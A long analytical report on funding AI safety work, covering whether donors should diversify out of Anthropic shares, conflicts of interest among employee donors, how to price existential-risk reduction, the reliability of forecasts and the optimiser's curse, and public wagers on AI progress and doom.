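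If only a tenth of the AI safety field's money is in Anthropic, a donor should hold their Anthropic shares, and holding is better by a wide margin if fast progress makes the work twice as urgent. If 70% of the field's money is in Anthropic, the donor should sell even if urgency doubles. The field would have $173 billion in the fast-progress scenario and $61 billion in the other, so most of the gains would come when it already had plenty of money.

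In this model, the best proportion to keep in Anthropic is about 17% if urgency doesn't change and 64% if it doubles. Doubling is a strong assumption, since with correlations between 0.2 and 0.5, and the volatility of AI progress scaled up to four years, urgency would be only 12% to 33% higher in the fast scenario. The best proportion would then be between 25% and 37%. *When to diversify?* suggests that a donor focused on AI risk might plausibly hold 20% in AI stocks. Similarly, in *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, someone worried about climate change holds 19% in an oil company rather than the usual 10%. Mission correlation can justify owning more of a stock than other investors do, but it rarely justifies keeping most of one's wealth in it.

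These estimates could be too low because the data on AI progress end before the current boom, and a leading AI company's value may follow progress more closely than chip stocks did. But the correlation could also have the opposite sign. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* suggests that AI shares may crash when AI goes badly and donations are most needed. This could happen if an AI disaster led governments to shut down large projects. In the two-scenario model, donors should hold no Anthropic shares if the work is twice as urgent when the shares fall. The same post mentions the reasonable counterargument that falling AI shares more often mean that AI has turned out less powerful than people expected.

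Some people object to AI safety donors owning AI shares at all, and compare them to climate donors who own oil companies. But one more buyer makes little difference to a large listed company. *When to diversify?* cites an estimate that each dollar invested enlarges the average listed American company by about three cents. The objection is stronger against investments in young private companies, which may depend on a few investors.

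### Bold with shares, cautious with grants

One adviser to wealthy donors argues that most of them take too much risk with their investments and too little with their gifts. They keep money they plan to give away in a single volatile stock, then give it only to large organisations with the strongest evidence, such as several randomised trials. The adviser thinks people do this because a failed grant is more embarrassing than a failed investment, and harder to explain to a spouse or to the friend who recommended it.

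The proposed remedy is to diversify the wealth and make riskier grants. A donor might put about 70% into well-tested work, 20% to 30% into funds that back riskier projects, and up to 10% directly into long shots. The chance of a spectacular success depends heavily on the number of risky grants. If 4% of them succeed spectacularly, as with venture capital investments, and each succeeds or fails independently, a donor who makes five has an 82% chance of no such success, while one who makes a hundred has less than a 2% chance.

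The best reason for treating shares and grants differently is that one failed experiment doesn't affect another, while a fall in Anthropic's share price hurts every donor who holds the shares. Readers asked why donors should keep a low-risk core if a riskier opportunity has a higher expected value. The adviser, who had suggested a moderate split for donors in general, replied that a less cautious one would also be defensible. The readers' objection applies more to global health than to AI safety, where randomised trials have supported few grants.

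### Giving now or later

Kaufman instead reasoned that if much more money will reach the charities you support next year, your own dollars are worth more to them now. If utility is logarithmic and the field's yearly spending rises from $1.6 billion to $8 billion, an additional dollar will do a fifth as much good, so a donor who waits has to multiply the money fivefold to break even.

That calculation may exaggerate how fast the value of grants falls. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025 while tripling its staff, and one of its grantmakers judged that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the field had good projects waiting for funding and too few people to assess them. The same grantmaker estimated that between 30 and 60 people worldwide do serious evaluation of AI safety grants. Spending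 early on training more evaluators could increase the impact of later grants.

The argument for waiting depends on having something worth buying later. By one estimate, funding AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence arrives would take only $7 billion in today's money. This assumes that their spending grows by 60% a year and, very optimistically, that donors' investments double every year. If investments grew at 10% a year, five years of the same spending would cost about $18 billion, still a small part of $105 billion. The estimate comes with a proposal to keep most of the rest to buy computing power, so that AI systems could do safety research at the critical time. That could take tens of billions of dollars, but nobody knows whether companies would sell the computing power then, or whether donors could use it well.

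Lock-ups prevent most Anthropic shareholders from selling until spring, so Kaufman's advice mainly concerns people with other money. In principle, a donor with cash could fund projects that an Anthropic employee chooses today, and the employee could fund projects of the donor's choice after selling. Such a deal would depend on trust, and the donor would take on some of the employee's share-price risk.

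Many employees will put their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. This makes it easy to commit the money and postpone deciding where it goes. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all early on, partly because they are busy. Adam Nash, whose company runs such accounts for Anthropic's staff, told Pollard he expects this younger generation to give faster.

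### Whether shareholders can judge the company

Much AI safety work consists of criticising or checking AI companies, and people who own Anthropic shares will soon fund a large part of it. Transformer quotes a prediction that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and will favour charities whose work suits their interests. Alignment research and safety evaluations would then be well funded, while campaigns to halt AI development would get very little. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has noted that its employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review its safety claims.

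One Anthropic employee, who has pledged half of their shares to charity, replied that the shares hardly affect their judgement. The employee argued that giving them up would change little, because colleagues who support the same causes own far more, and the employee would still want Anthropic to make money for those causes. The employee thought that friends and workplace distort people's views far more than shares do. Others answered that people can't observe their own biases, so not noticing a bias is weak evidence that it isn't there. If wanting to fund good causes gives everyone a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, as this reply implies, pledging shares to charity removes the personal profit but not that reason. The same applies to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, who moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it.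 Selling the shares and buying something unrelated would do more to reduce the conflict of interest, and would also reduce the field's financial risk.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* accepts that some employees will fund their employer's critics, as people who work for drug companies sometimes do. It claims that enough employees share the same information, friends, advisers and financial interest to shift the field as a whole. Governments and older foundations such as Hewlett and MacArthur have begun to pay for AI safety work, which should weaken the effect. The grants that employees make once they can sell their shares will show how strong the effect is.

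Some organisations have protected themselves by refusing the money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, accepts no donations from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It told the publication Transformer that it has usually been stricter than this. Such a rule is easiest to keep when other donors can replace the refused gifts, but a growing share of the other donors in AI safety own Anthropic stock.

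## Stating probabilities: forecasts, prizes and prices for risk reduction

Donors need some idea of how much risk an AI safety grant would remove before they can say whether it is a better use of money than another year in Anthropic shares. Many of them state this as a number. Effective altruists have published their estimates of the odds of an AI catastrophe, offered large prizes for changing those estimates, and tried to work out what a small reduction in existential risk should cost. Researchers have tested how informative such forecasts are for the next few months or years, but nobody can run the same test on forecasts of extinction.

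### Paying people to change a funder's mind

In September 2022, seven weeks before its team resigned, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its views about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The fund defined AGI roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. It said its views would affect how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few outsiders had examined them.

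| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The probabilities were the personal views of Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund. He said they came from blending several rough models and intuitions, not from a statistical model he trusted. He called them "fair betting odds", meaning he would be about equally willing to bet on either side, although the contest paid for arguments rather than winning bets.

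The 15% applies only if someone develops AGI by 2070, and Beckstead gave no probability for that. But he said the probability he assigned to each year declined until 2100, to about half its starting level. If the decline is steady and the total reaches 60% by 2100, the chance of AGI is 20% by 2043, which matches the table, and about 41% by 2070. His overall risk of catastrophe from AGI developed by 2070 was therefore 0.41 × 0.15, or about 6%. An argument that moved the 15% to the lower threshold would have cut this to about 3%, and one that moved it to the upper threshold would have raised it to more than 14%.

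Numbers also let us check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. A person who expects future arguments to raise their probability, on average, should raise it now. If Beckstead had been sure that the entries would move his 15% to either 7% or 35%, he should have put the chance of moving to 35% at 2/7, because 2/7 × 35% + 5/7 × 7% = 15%.

Under the rules, the fund itself would judge whether an entry had changed its views. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety would admit the spending was a mistake. He therefore planned to appoint a panel of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, who could award up to $200,000 or more to an entrant the fund had wrongly passed over. He also conceded that the largest prizes rewarded people for disagreeing with him.

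The contest never reached a result. After the fund's team resigned, Beckstead added a note saying that the contest was very unlikely to pay anyone. Open Philanthropy started a smaller contest in March 2023, partly so that people would publish work they had begun for the first one. It offered $225,000 for six winning essays and set no numerical thresholds (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) explained in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the funder wanted essays that would influence its views.

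Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports that the contest received 135 entries. One of the two first prizes, worth $50,000 each, went to an essay arguing that financial markets expected neither safe nor dangerous AGI within 30 years. Other winning essays argued that deceptive AI was less than 1% likely by default, or that AI trained to imitate people was probably safe. The judges rewarded clear arguments even when they rejected the conclusions. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff said afterwards that the winning essays, taken together, hadn't changed the judges' views much. A funder can learn from such a contest without changing its mind, but outsiders can't tell whether this one changed any grants.

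### What should a basis point cost?

To decide which projects to support, funders need a price for reducing risk as well as a probability of catastrophe. They often express this price in dollars per basis point (0.01%) of existential risk removed. In November 2021 a researcher asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what the price should be and suggested $100 million to $1 billion. The researcher was comfortable funding projects that reliably removed a basis point for $100 million, but leaned weakly against funding those that did so for $1 billion.

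At those prices, a $10 million grant has to cut existential risk by between one in 100,000 and one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, even the smaller reduction saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. The best global health charities need around $5,000 to save a life, so the grant looks more cost-effective than they are, even to a donor who gives no weight to future generations.

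But nobody can observe a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction, so a grantmaker has to estimate it from guesses. Suppose that a hypothetical project costs $10 million, that AI risk is 6%, that a tenth of that risk comes from the problem the project addresses, and that the research has a 5% chance of solving the problem. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that AI companies will use the solution and would not have found it themselves. The project then reduces risk by 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.15 basis points, at a price of $67 million per basis point. If each of the last three guesses is twice as high as it should be, the price rises to about $530 million. If each is three times as high, the price rises to $1.8 billion, and the project goes from an excellent buy to one that the researcher would probably have turned down. Rethink Priorities and others have built much more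 detailed models, but the added detail doesn't make the guesses more reliable.

Other people in the forum discussion reached similar prices, though not always independently. One started from somebody else's guess that grants from a fund for long-term causes do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants. A basis point of extinction risk is equivalent to 800,000 lives today. The commenter assumed that global health charities could save a life for $4,250, so saving that many would cost them $3.4 billion. Dividing by 10 to 100 gave an implied price of $34 million to $340 million per basis point. The commenter warned that this was the wrong method, because it meant assuming the answer and working backwards.

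Some of the disagreement came from people answering different questions. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves about 800,000 living people in expectation. Saving that many at $5,000 each would cost $4 billion, so a basis point is worth at least that much to someone who cares only about people alive now. Someone who gives full weight to future generations can justify a figure in the trillions. But funders have limited budgets and should look for the cheapest basis points, even if they would pay far more.

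A funder can get a rough benchmark by dividing the money available by the risk to be removed. If the $105 billion that Anthropic's shares might eventually provide for good AI safety work could remove all of Beckstead's 6%, the average price would be about $170 million per basis point. If projects cost much more than this per basis point, the money would run out before the risk was removed. The calculation doesn't show whether anyone can remove the risk at that price.

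In September 2022 the researcher behind the estimate of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point added a warning that it was off the cuff and "very not robust". By then the researcher saw more reasons to think the estimate was too low than too high, and worried that people would base large decisions on it.

### Do precise probabilities contain more information than words?

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success. They called this "a fair chance" in their written advice to President Kennedy, who took it to mean that the odds were good.

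*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) begins with this story and then tests whether numbers would help in general. The study used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made in a contest funded by a US intelligence agency. Between 2011 and 2015, the volunteers answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

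The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it happens (0.4²) and 0.36 if it doesn't (0.6²), so lower scores are better. The researchers then divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few equal categories, replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its category, and rescored them. Seven categories are about as precise as a list of phrases such as "unlikely" and "very likely", and three are about as precise as low, medium and high confidence. With two, the reader learns only which outcome is more likely. The table shows how much rounding increased the error on a typical question.

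| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Most people could express their forecasts almost as accurately with seven well-chosen phrases as with exact percentages. The best forecasters would lose much more accuracy, partly because their errors are so small that any increase is proportionally large. Practice and an hour's training in probability mattered more than education or numeracy in predicting who benefited from precision.

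These results are strong evidence that numerical forecasts of world events can be informative. But the forecasts in the study were about events 76 days away on average, while p(doom) often covers the rest of the century.

The results for very low and very high probabilities are also less reassuring than the overall figures. Among forecasts below about 14% or above about 86%, Friedman and colleagues found that rounding still made superforecasters much less accurate. For forecasters as a whole, it raised the average error by 3.4% but slightly reduced the error on a typical question. Many people who said 1% or 2% would have been about as accurate if they had said 7%. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped most with very rare events, but that is mainly true of people with exceptional skill. Grantmakers who estimate risk reductions of one in 100,000 are working at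 the end of the scale where ordinary forecasters showed the least skill at making precise estimates.

### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They tried to persuade each other, but their views on AI hardly converged. The typical expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave it 0.38%, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

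That gap can decide whether a grant is worth making. Suppose that a $100 million programme would remove one-thousandth of the risk of extinction from AI. It would cost about $330 million per basis point on the experts' figure, well within the range suggested on the forum, but $2.6 billion on the superforecasters' figure. Open Philanthropy, which later funded the institute, gave it $75,000 for the tournament and called the results the best recent challenge to its own view of AI, as Schukraft reported.

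By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four tests of AI, and experts had given it 24.6%. In July 2025, an AI system performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6% likely.

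The four tests are weak evidence that the experts are also more trustworthy about extinction. All four reflected the same surge in AI progress, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. People who expect all technologies to advance quickly would do well on AI and badly on hydrogen without knowing much about either.

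Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though it still didn't beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view about extinction.

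### Forecasts of AI scored in 2026

People who follow AI closely have done better in some recent forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the survey forecasts of 421 people. Three-quarters of them gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on a test of difficult mathematics (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved) and on a test of machine learning research. But they expected AI to solve 62% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and it solved 82%.

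The forecasters did worse on AI's effects on the world. They underestimated the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion against a median forecast of $16 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

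Forecasts made in 2026 became outdated even faster. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median answer was 3.4 hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The same experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050.

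Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, scored her own predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In January she had named ten tasks for the year, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. By August, AI had solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, but it was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra thought that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't think this should automatically raise her probability of more extreme outcomes, partly because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which are also easier for AI.

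The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In late 2025, 21 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in December 2059. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician released a proof he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software that checked the proof, certified it as correct.

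Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a year and a half of forecasts from several groups. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, as developments they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

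Some of the boldest forecasters did overshoot. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario, but that AI had sped up AI research less than the scenario's writers expected. The research speedup matters more to their argument than revenue does, because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development.

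### Why a good record says little about p(doom)

These results are a good reason to expect AI to advance faster than most forecasters have predicted, but a much weaker reason to believe any particular p(doom), which depends on more than the speed of AI progress. If recent progress persuaded Beckstead to raise his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070 from 41% to 82%, and he kept his 15% estimate of the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, his estimate of the overall risk would double from 6% to 12%. Someone who agreed with him about timing but put the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives at 1% would estimate the overall risk at below 1%. Scores on mathematics tests can't show which of them is right about what happens after AGI.

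The outcome won't settle the disagreement either. If no AI-caused extinction happens by 2100, the people who said 0.38% will have given that outcome a 99.62% probability, and those who said 3% will have given it 97%. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.03 to 1, so an observer who began undecided between the two forecasts should become only 50.7% confident in the lower one. If extinction does happen, nobody will be around to update, so a rule that predicts no change will look correct on this question whenever anyone can check it.

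To find nearer events that could resolve the disagreement, researchers brought together a group of experts who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a group of sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who put it at 0.12%. The two groups searched for questions with answers by 2030 that would do most to change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

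In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) writes that people known for forecasting AI's abilities well have done worse on politics, economics and culture. They often succeeded by taking steady trends seriously, and elections and treaties seldom follow such trends. If governments and companies increasingly determine how AI turns out, a track record of forecasting benchmarks will become less useful.

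AI systems can now make ordinary forecasts cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems are about as accurate as superforecasters on a standard set of questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that researchers now need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of question. He begins with conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another. A price per basis point of risk reduction depends on such a forecast, because the reduction is the difference between the risk if a project goes ahead and the risk if it doesn't.

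### False precision and borrowed numbers

Critics often object that giving a figure such as 15% implies more knowledge than anyone has. The philosophers Hájek and Strasser raised this problem of false precision in their review of a report on AI timelines. Intelligence analysts have long made a similar complaint. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, quoted by Friedman and colleagues, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except greater conviction.

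Their data are a fairly good answer to Lowenthal for events a few months away, since drawing fine distinctions between probabilities did make forecasts more accurate. There is no such evidence for AI catastrophe, where the best defence of numbers is practical. A funder who calls the risk "serious" still has to decide whether to spend $10 million or $100 million, and will implicitly use some probability to do so. Stating that probability lets other people find mistakes in it. For example, the invented grant with a price of $67 million per basis point is easy to criticise because all four guesses behind it are visible.

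Giving a range instead, such as 3% to 35%, is more candid but doesn't avoid the problem, because a range of probabilities has the same effect as its average in a simple expected value calculation. The range is still useful because it shows how easily new evidence could change the estimate. If one good essay could halve a 15% estimate, funders have reason to pay for more research before making large, irreversible grants. They have reason to act on the same estimate if it has survived years of criticism. Beckstead's table was unusual in conveying some of this, because the prizes showed which changes he considered possible and how much he would pay for them.

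A published number can also influence the people who see it. The forum estimate of $100 million to $1 billion is an example. Its author noted that others had independently reached similar figures, but worried about information cascades, in which people copy each other and mistake the agreement for evidence. A charity evaluator later collected the prices people had suggested, most of them quick guesses from that discussion and a related one, and used the median of about $1 billion as a tentative standard for recommending charities. It warned that the figures were not robust enough for important decisions.

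Copying makes combining forecasts less useful, because averaging reduces error only when people make different mistakes. If 20 people make independent estimates, averaging them reduces the variance of the error to a twentieth of one person's. If anchoring on the same source gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.5 + 0.5/20, or 52.5% of one person's, which is slightly worse than averaging two independent estimates. Funders can reduce this problem by asking advisers to write down their estimates before seeing anyone else's. They may also want to keep their own price per basis point private, because applicants who know it can work backwards to an estimate that meets it.

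### The optimiser's curse

Even honest, independent estimates lead to disappointment if a funder picks the options with the highest estimates, because those options are often the most overestimated. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

The size of the correction depends on how much projects differ and how noisy the estimates are. Suppose that the true values of projects follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that estimation adds random errors with a variance of 9. The expected true value of a project is then

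estimate × 1 / (1 + 9)

so an estimate of 6 implies an expected true value of only 0.6. Nine-tenths of the apparent advantage is noise.

An estimate of 6 is unsurprising here, because a funder who compares 20 such projects will usually see a top estimate of about 5.9. Funding that project gives an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0 for picking at random and about 1.87 for a funder who could see the true values. Rough estimates are still useful, because they capture about a third of the possible gain, but a funder who believes the 5.9 will spend far too much on the project.

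The correction shrinks equally noisy estimates in the same proportion, so it can change the ranking only when some estimates are noisier than others, as when a funder compares speculative projects with well-understood ones. Suppose another project has an estimate of only 2, but its estimation error has a variance of 1. Its expected true value is 2 × 1/(1 + 1), or 1.0, which makes it better than the project with an estimate of 6. A funder who ranks a malaria charity and an AI safety project by their raw estimates will therefore tend to favour the AI safety project too much.

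The correction is weaker, but still needed, if a few projects are hundreds of times better than the rest. AI safety grantmakers could argue that this is the case and that a bell curve is therefore the wrong model. Suppose a typical project costs $1 billion per basis point and a new proposal claims to cost $10 million per basis point, making it 100 times better, or two tenfold steps. If values and errors both multiply, the correction applies to the number of tenfold steps. If the errors in those steps have three times the variance of the true differences between projects, the funder should keep a quarter of the two steps, or half a step. The proposal then most likely costs about $320 million per basis point, which is still about three times better than usual.

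Applying the correction requires knowing how much projects really differ and how wrong the estimates tend to be. Nobody has measured either in AI safety, so a sceptic and an enthusiast can assume different variances and each defend the conclusion they started with. Better evaluation would help whichever of them is right. If it cut the error variance in the 20-project example from 9 to 4, the expected value of the top choice would rise from 0.59 to 0.84, a gain of about 40% from the same list of projects.

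## Public wagers on AI progress and catastrophe

Public bets are supposed to make misjudged or insincere forecasts expensive. Without them, a grantmaker who overestimates a project rarely suffers for it, and neither does someone who announces a high p(doom) to sound serious or a low one to sound sensible. People who disagree about AI have staked between $100 and $200,000 on their views.

The odds a person accepts put a limit on what they believe. In August 2026, Will MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll that US output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The terms are in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). If MacAskill's probability of such growth is q, he expects to profit when

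40,000q > 10,000(1 − q)

which means when q is above 20%. Moll expects to profit if his own probability is below 20%. The bet shows which side of 20% each man is on, but not how far.

The economist Alex Tabarrok gave public betting its slogan in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012), written during an argument over Nate Silver's election forecasts. He suggested that a blind trust bet part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side, so that Silver would have no reason to shade his forecasts. But a random bet at odds from Silver's own model breaks even on average, however bad the model is, so it does not tax bad forecasts. The penalty for a bad forecast comes from an opponent who picks the side that the forecaster has underpriced. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok added that the tax reduces the supply of bullshit, because people who may have to bet think more carefully before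 they speak.

However, bets don't always reveal beliefs. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes the economist Noah Smith's objection that a bet's risk depends on what else the bettor owns. An Anthropic employee who expects rapid progress might bet on a slump to insure their shares. Tabarrok replied that most personal bets are about things that no other asset tracks, so they make poor insurance. His reply is weaker for AI, because many likely bettors own shares in the companies they are betting about.

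Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, feared that a duty to bet would tax ideas, and suggested looking at people's investments instead. The economist Bryan Caplan, who has bet publicly for nearly two decades, replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that a portfolio reveals views on only a few questions, all bundled together. In his example on Econlib, someone who predicts that unemployment will fall to 4% may have no reason to buy shares, because share prices may already reflect the fall, but should be happy to bet against a person who says it won't happen.

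Agreeing on terms can be as useful as the bet. Here, the terms turned a vague argument about "explosive growth" into a claim about one published data series. In the day or so between Moll's first proposal and the final agreement, the two sides decided to measure growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a deep recession would not count. They also specified that "per capita" counts only humans, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

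### Betting on the end of the world

A pessimist who wins an ordinary bet on human extinction can't collect. In 2017 Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, avoided this problem by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms, under which the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth."

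If the world survives, Yudkowsky will have repaid double after 13 years, the same as a loan at 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year above inflation. Suppose that he could otherwise earn a real return of 3%. Then $200 in 2030 is worth 200/1.03^13, or $136, in 2017. If p is his probability of doom before the deadline, the bet pays him when

100 > 136(1 − p)

so p has to be above about 27%.

That isn't a firm lower bound on his pessimism, because a bank loan at 3% would have given him the same $100 and left him owing $147 instead of $200 in 2030. Neither debt would be owed after the end of the world, so anyone who can borrow for less than 5.5% should prefer the loan, whatever their p(doom). Yudkowsky's acceptance of Caplan's terms suggests that he couldn't borrow so cheaply or had another motive. He gave one in the terms, which required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's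 "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world.

The bet is even weaker evidence of Caplan's beliefs. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, he is better off in every future in which he can spend the money, so he should accept even if he thinks doom is likely. Caplan partly recognised this, calling the wager primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

In 2026 Caplan made a second such bet, with Greg Colbourn, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone soon. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500 plus inflation if the world survives to the same date in 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Doubling the money in under four years means a real interest rate of at least 19%. If Colbourn can earn 3% elsewhere, the bet is worthwhile for him only if he thinks the probability of doom within those four years is above about 44%. This is much stronger evidence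 of sincere pessimism than Yudkowsky's bet, because few people with decent credit have to borrow at 19%.

The pessimist also has to do something worthwhile with the money before the deadline, because a pessimist who saves it gains nothing from being right. Colbourn had earlier made a similar bet with someone who paid €10,000 up front, and the money went to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development.

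Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy their last few years, and that they would if they took their own views seriously. This doesn't follow for most of them, because someone who gives doom a 20% chance over 13 years still expects an 80% chance of having to repay the loan. By the same reasoning as before, that belief raises the highest real interest rate worth paying from 3% to about 4.8%, which is too small an increase to justify heavy borrowing. Caplan's argument is stronger against people who see an 80% or 90% chance of doom within a few years.

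### What happened to the bets on progress

Bets on what AI will be able to do avoid these difficulties, because both sides expect to be around when the bets are settled. The break-even column below gives the probability above which the side more optimistic about AI expects to profit.

| Optimists v sceptics | The optimists win if | Break-even | Result or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky v Paul Christiano | AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | No money staked | Yudkowsky won in 2025 |
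| Matthew Barnett v Caplan | AI gets an A on five of Caplan's six latest midterm exams | About 50% | January 2029 |
| Miles Brundage v Gary Marcus | AI can do at least 8 of 10 listed tasks | 91% | End of 2027 |
| Marcus Abramovitch v Remmelt | AI company revenues don't crash by the end of 2026 | 83% | Abramovitch won in early 2026 |
| MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen v Moll and Andrew Ho | US output per person grows 15% in a year | 20% | End of 2033 |

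Yudkowsky and Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed about whether AI would advance suddenly or gradually. They struggled to turn this into a bet because they found few clear disagreements that would be settled before AI had transformed the world. They eventually chose to bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Christiano admitted mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He raised his estimate to 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, while Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more.

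In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote down in advance how losing would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff in AI abilities from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky would also earn "1 bit of epistemic credit" for having given the outcome twice the probability, so an observer who had trusted the two men equally would then trust him twice as much as Christiano. If AI had failed the challenge, to which Christiano gave 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, the same observer would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1. Christiano later withdrew this as a recommendation because neither man had studied the question carefully.

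In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that this revealed little about progress, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet, but the discussion includes no revised forecast from him. One reader remarked that they had lost track of which models of the world the bet was supposed to distinguish. According to *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, Michael Vassar, who took the sceptical side of that separate bet, had asked his opponent how winning such bets could get people to update their views.

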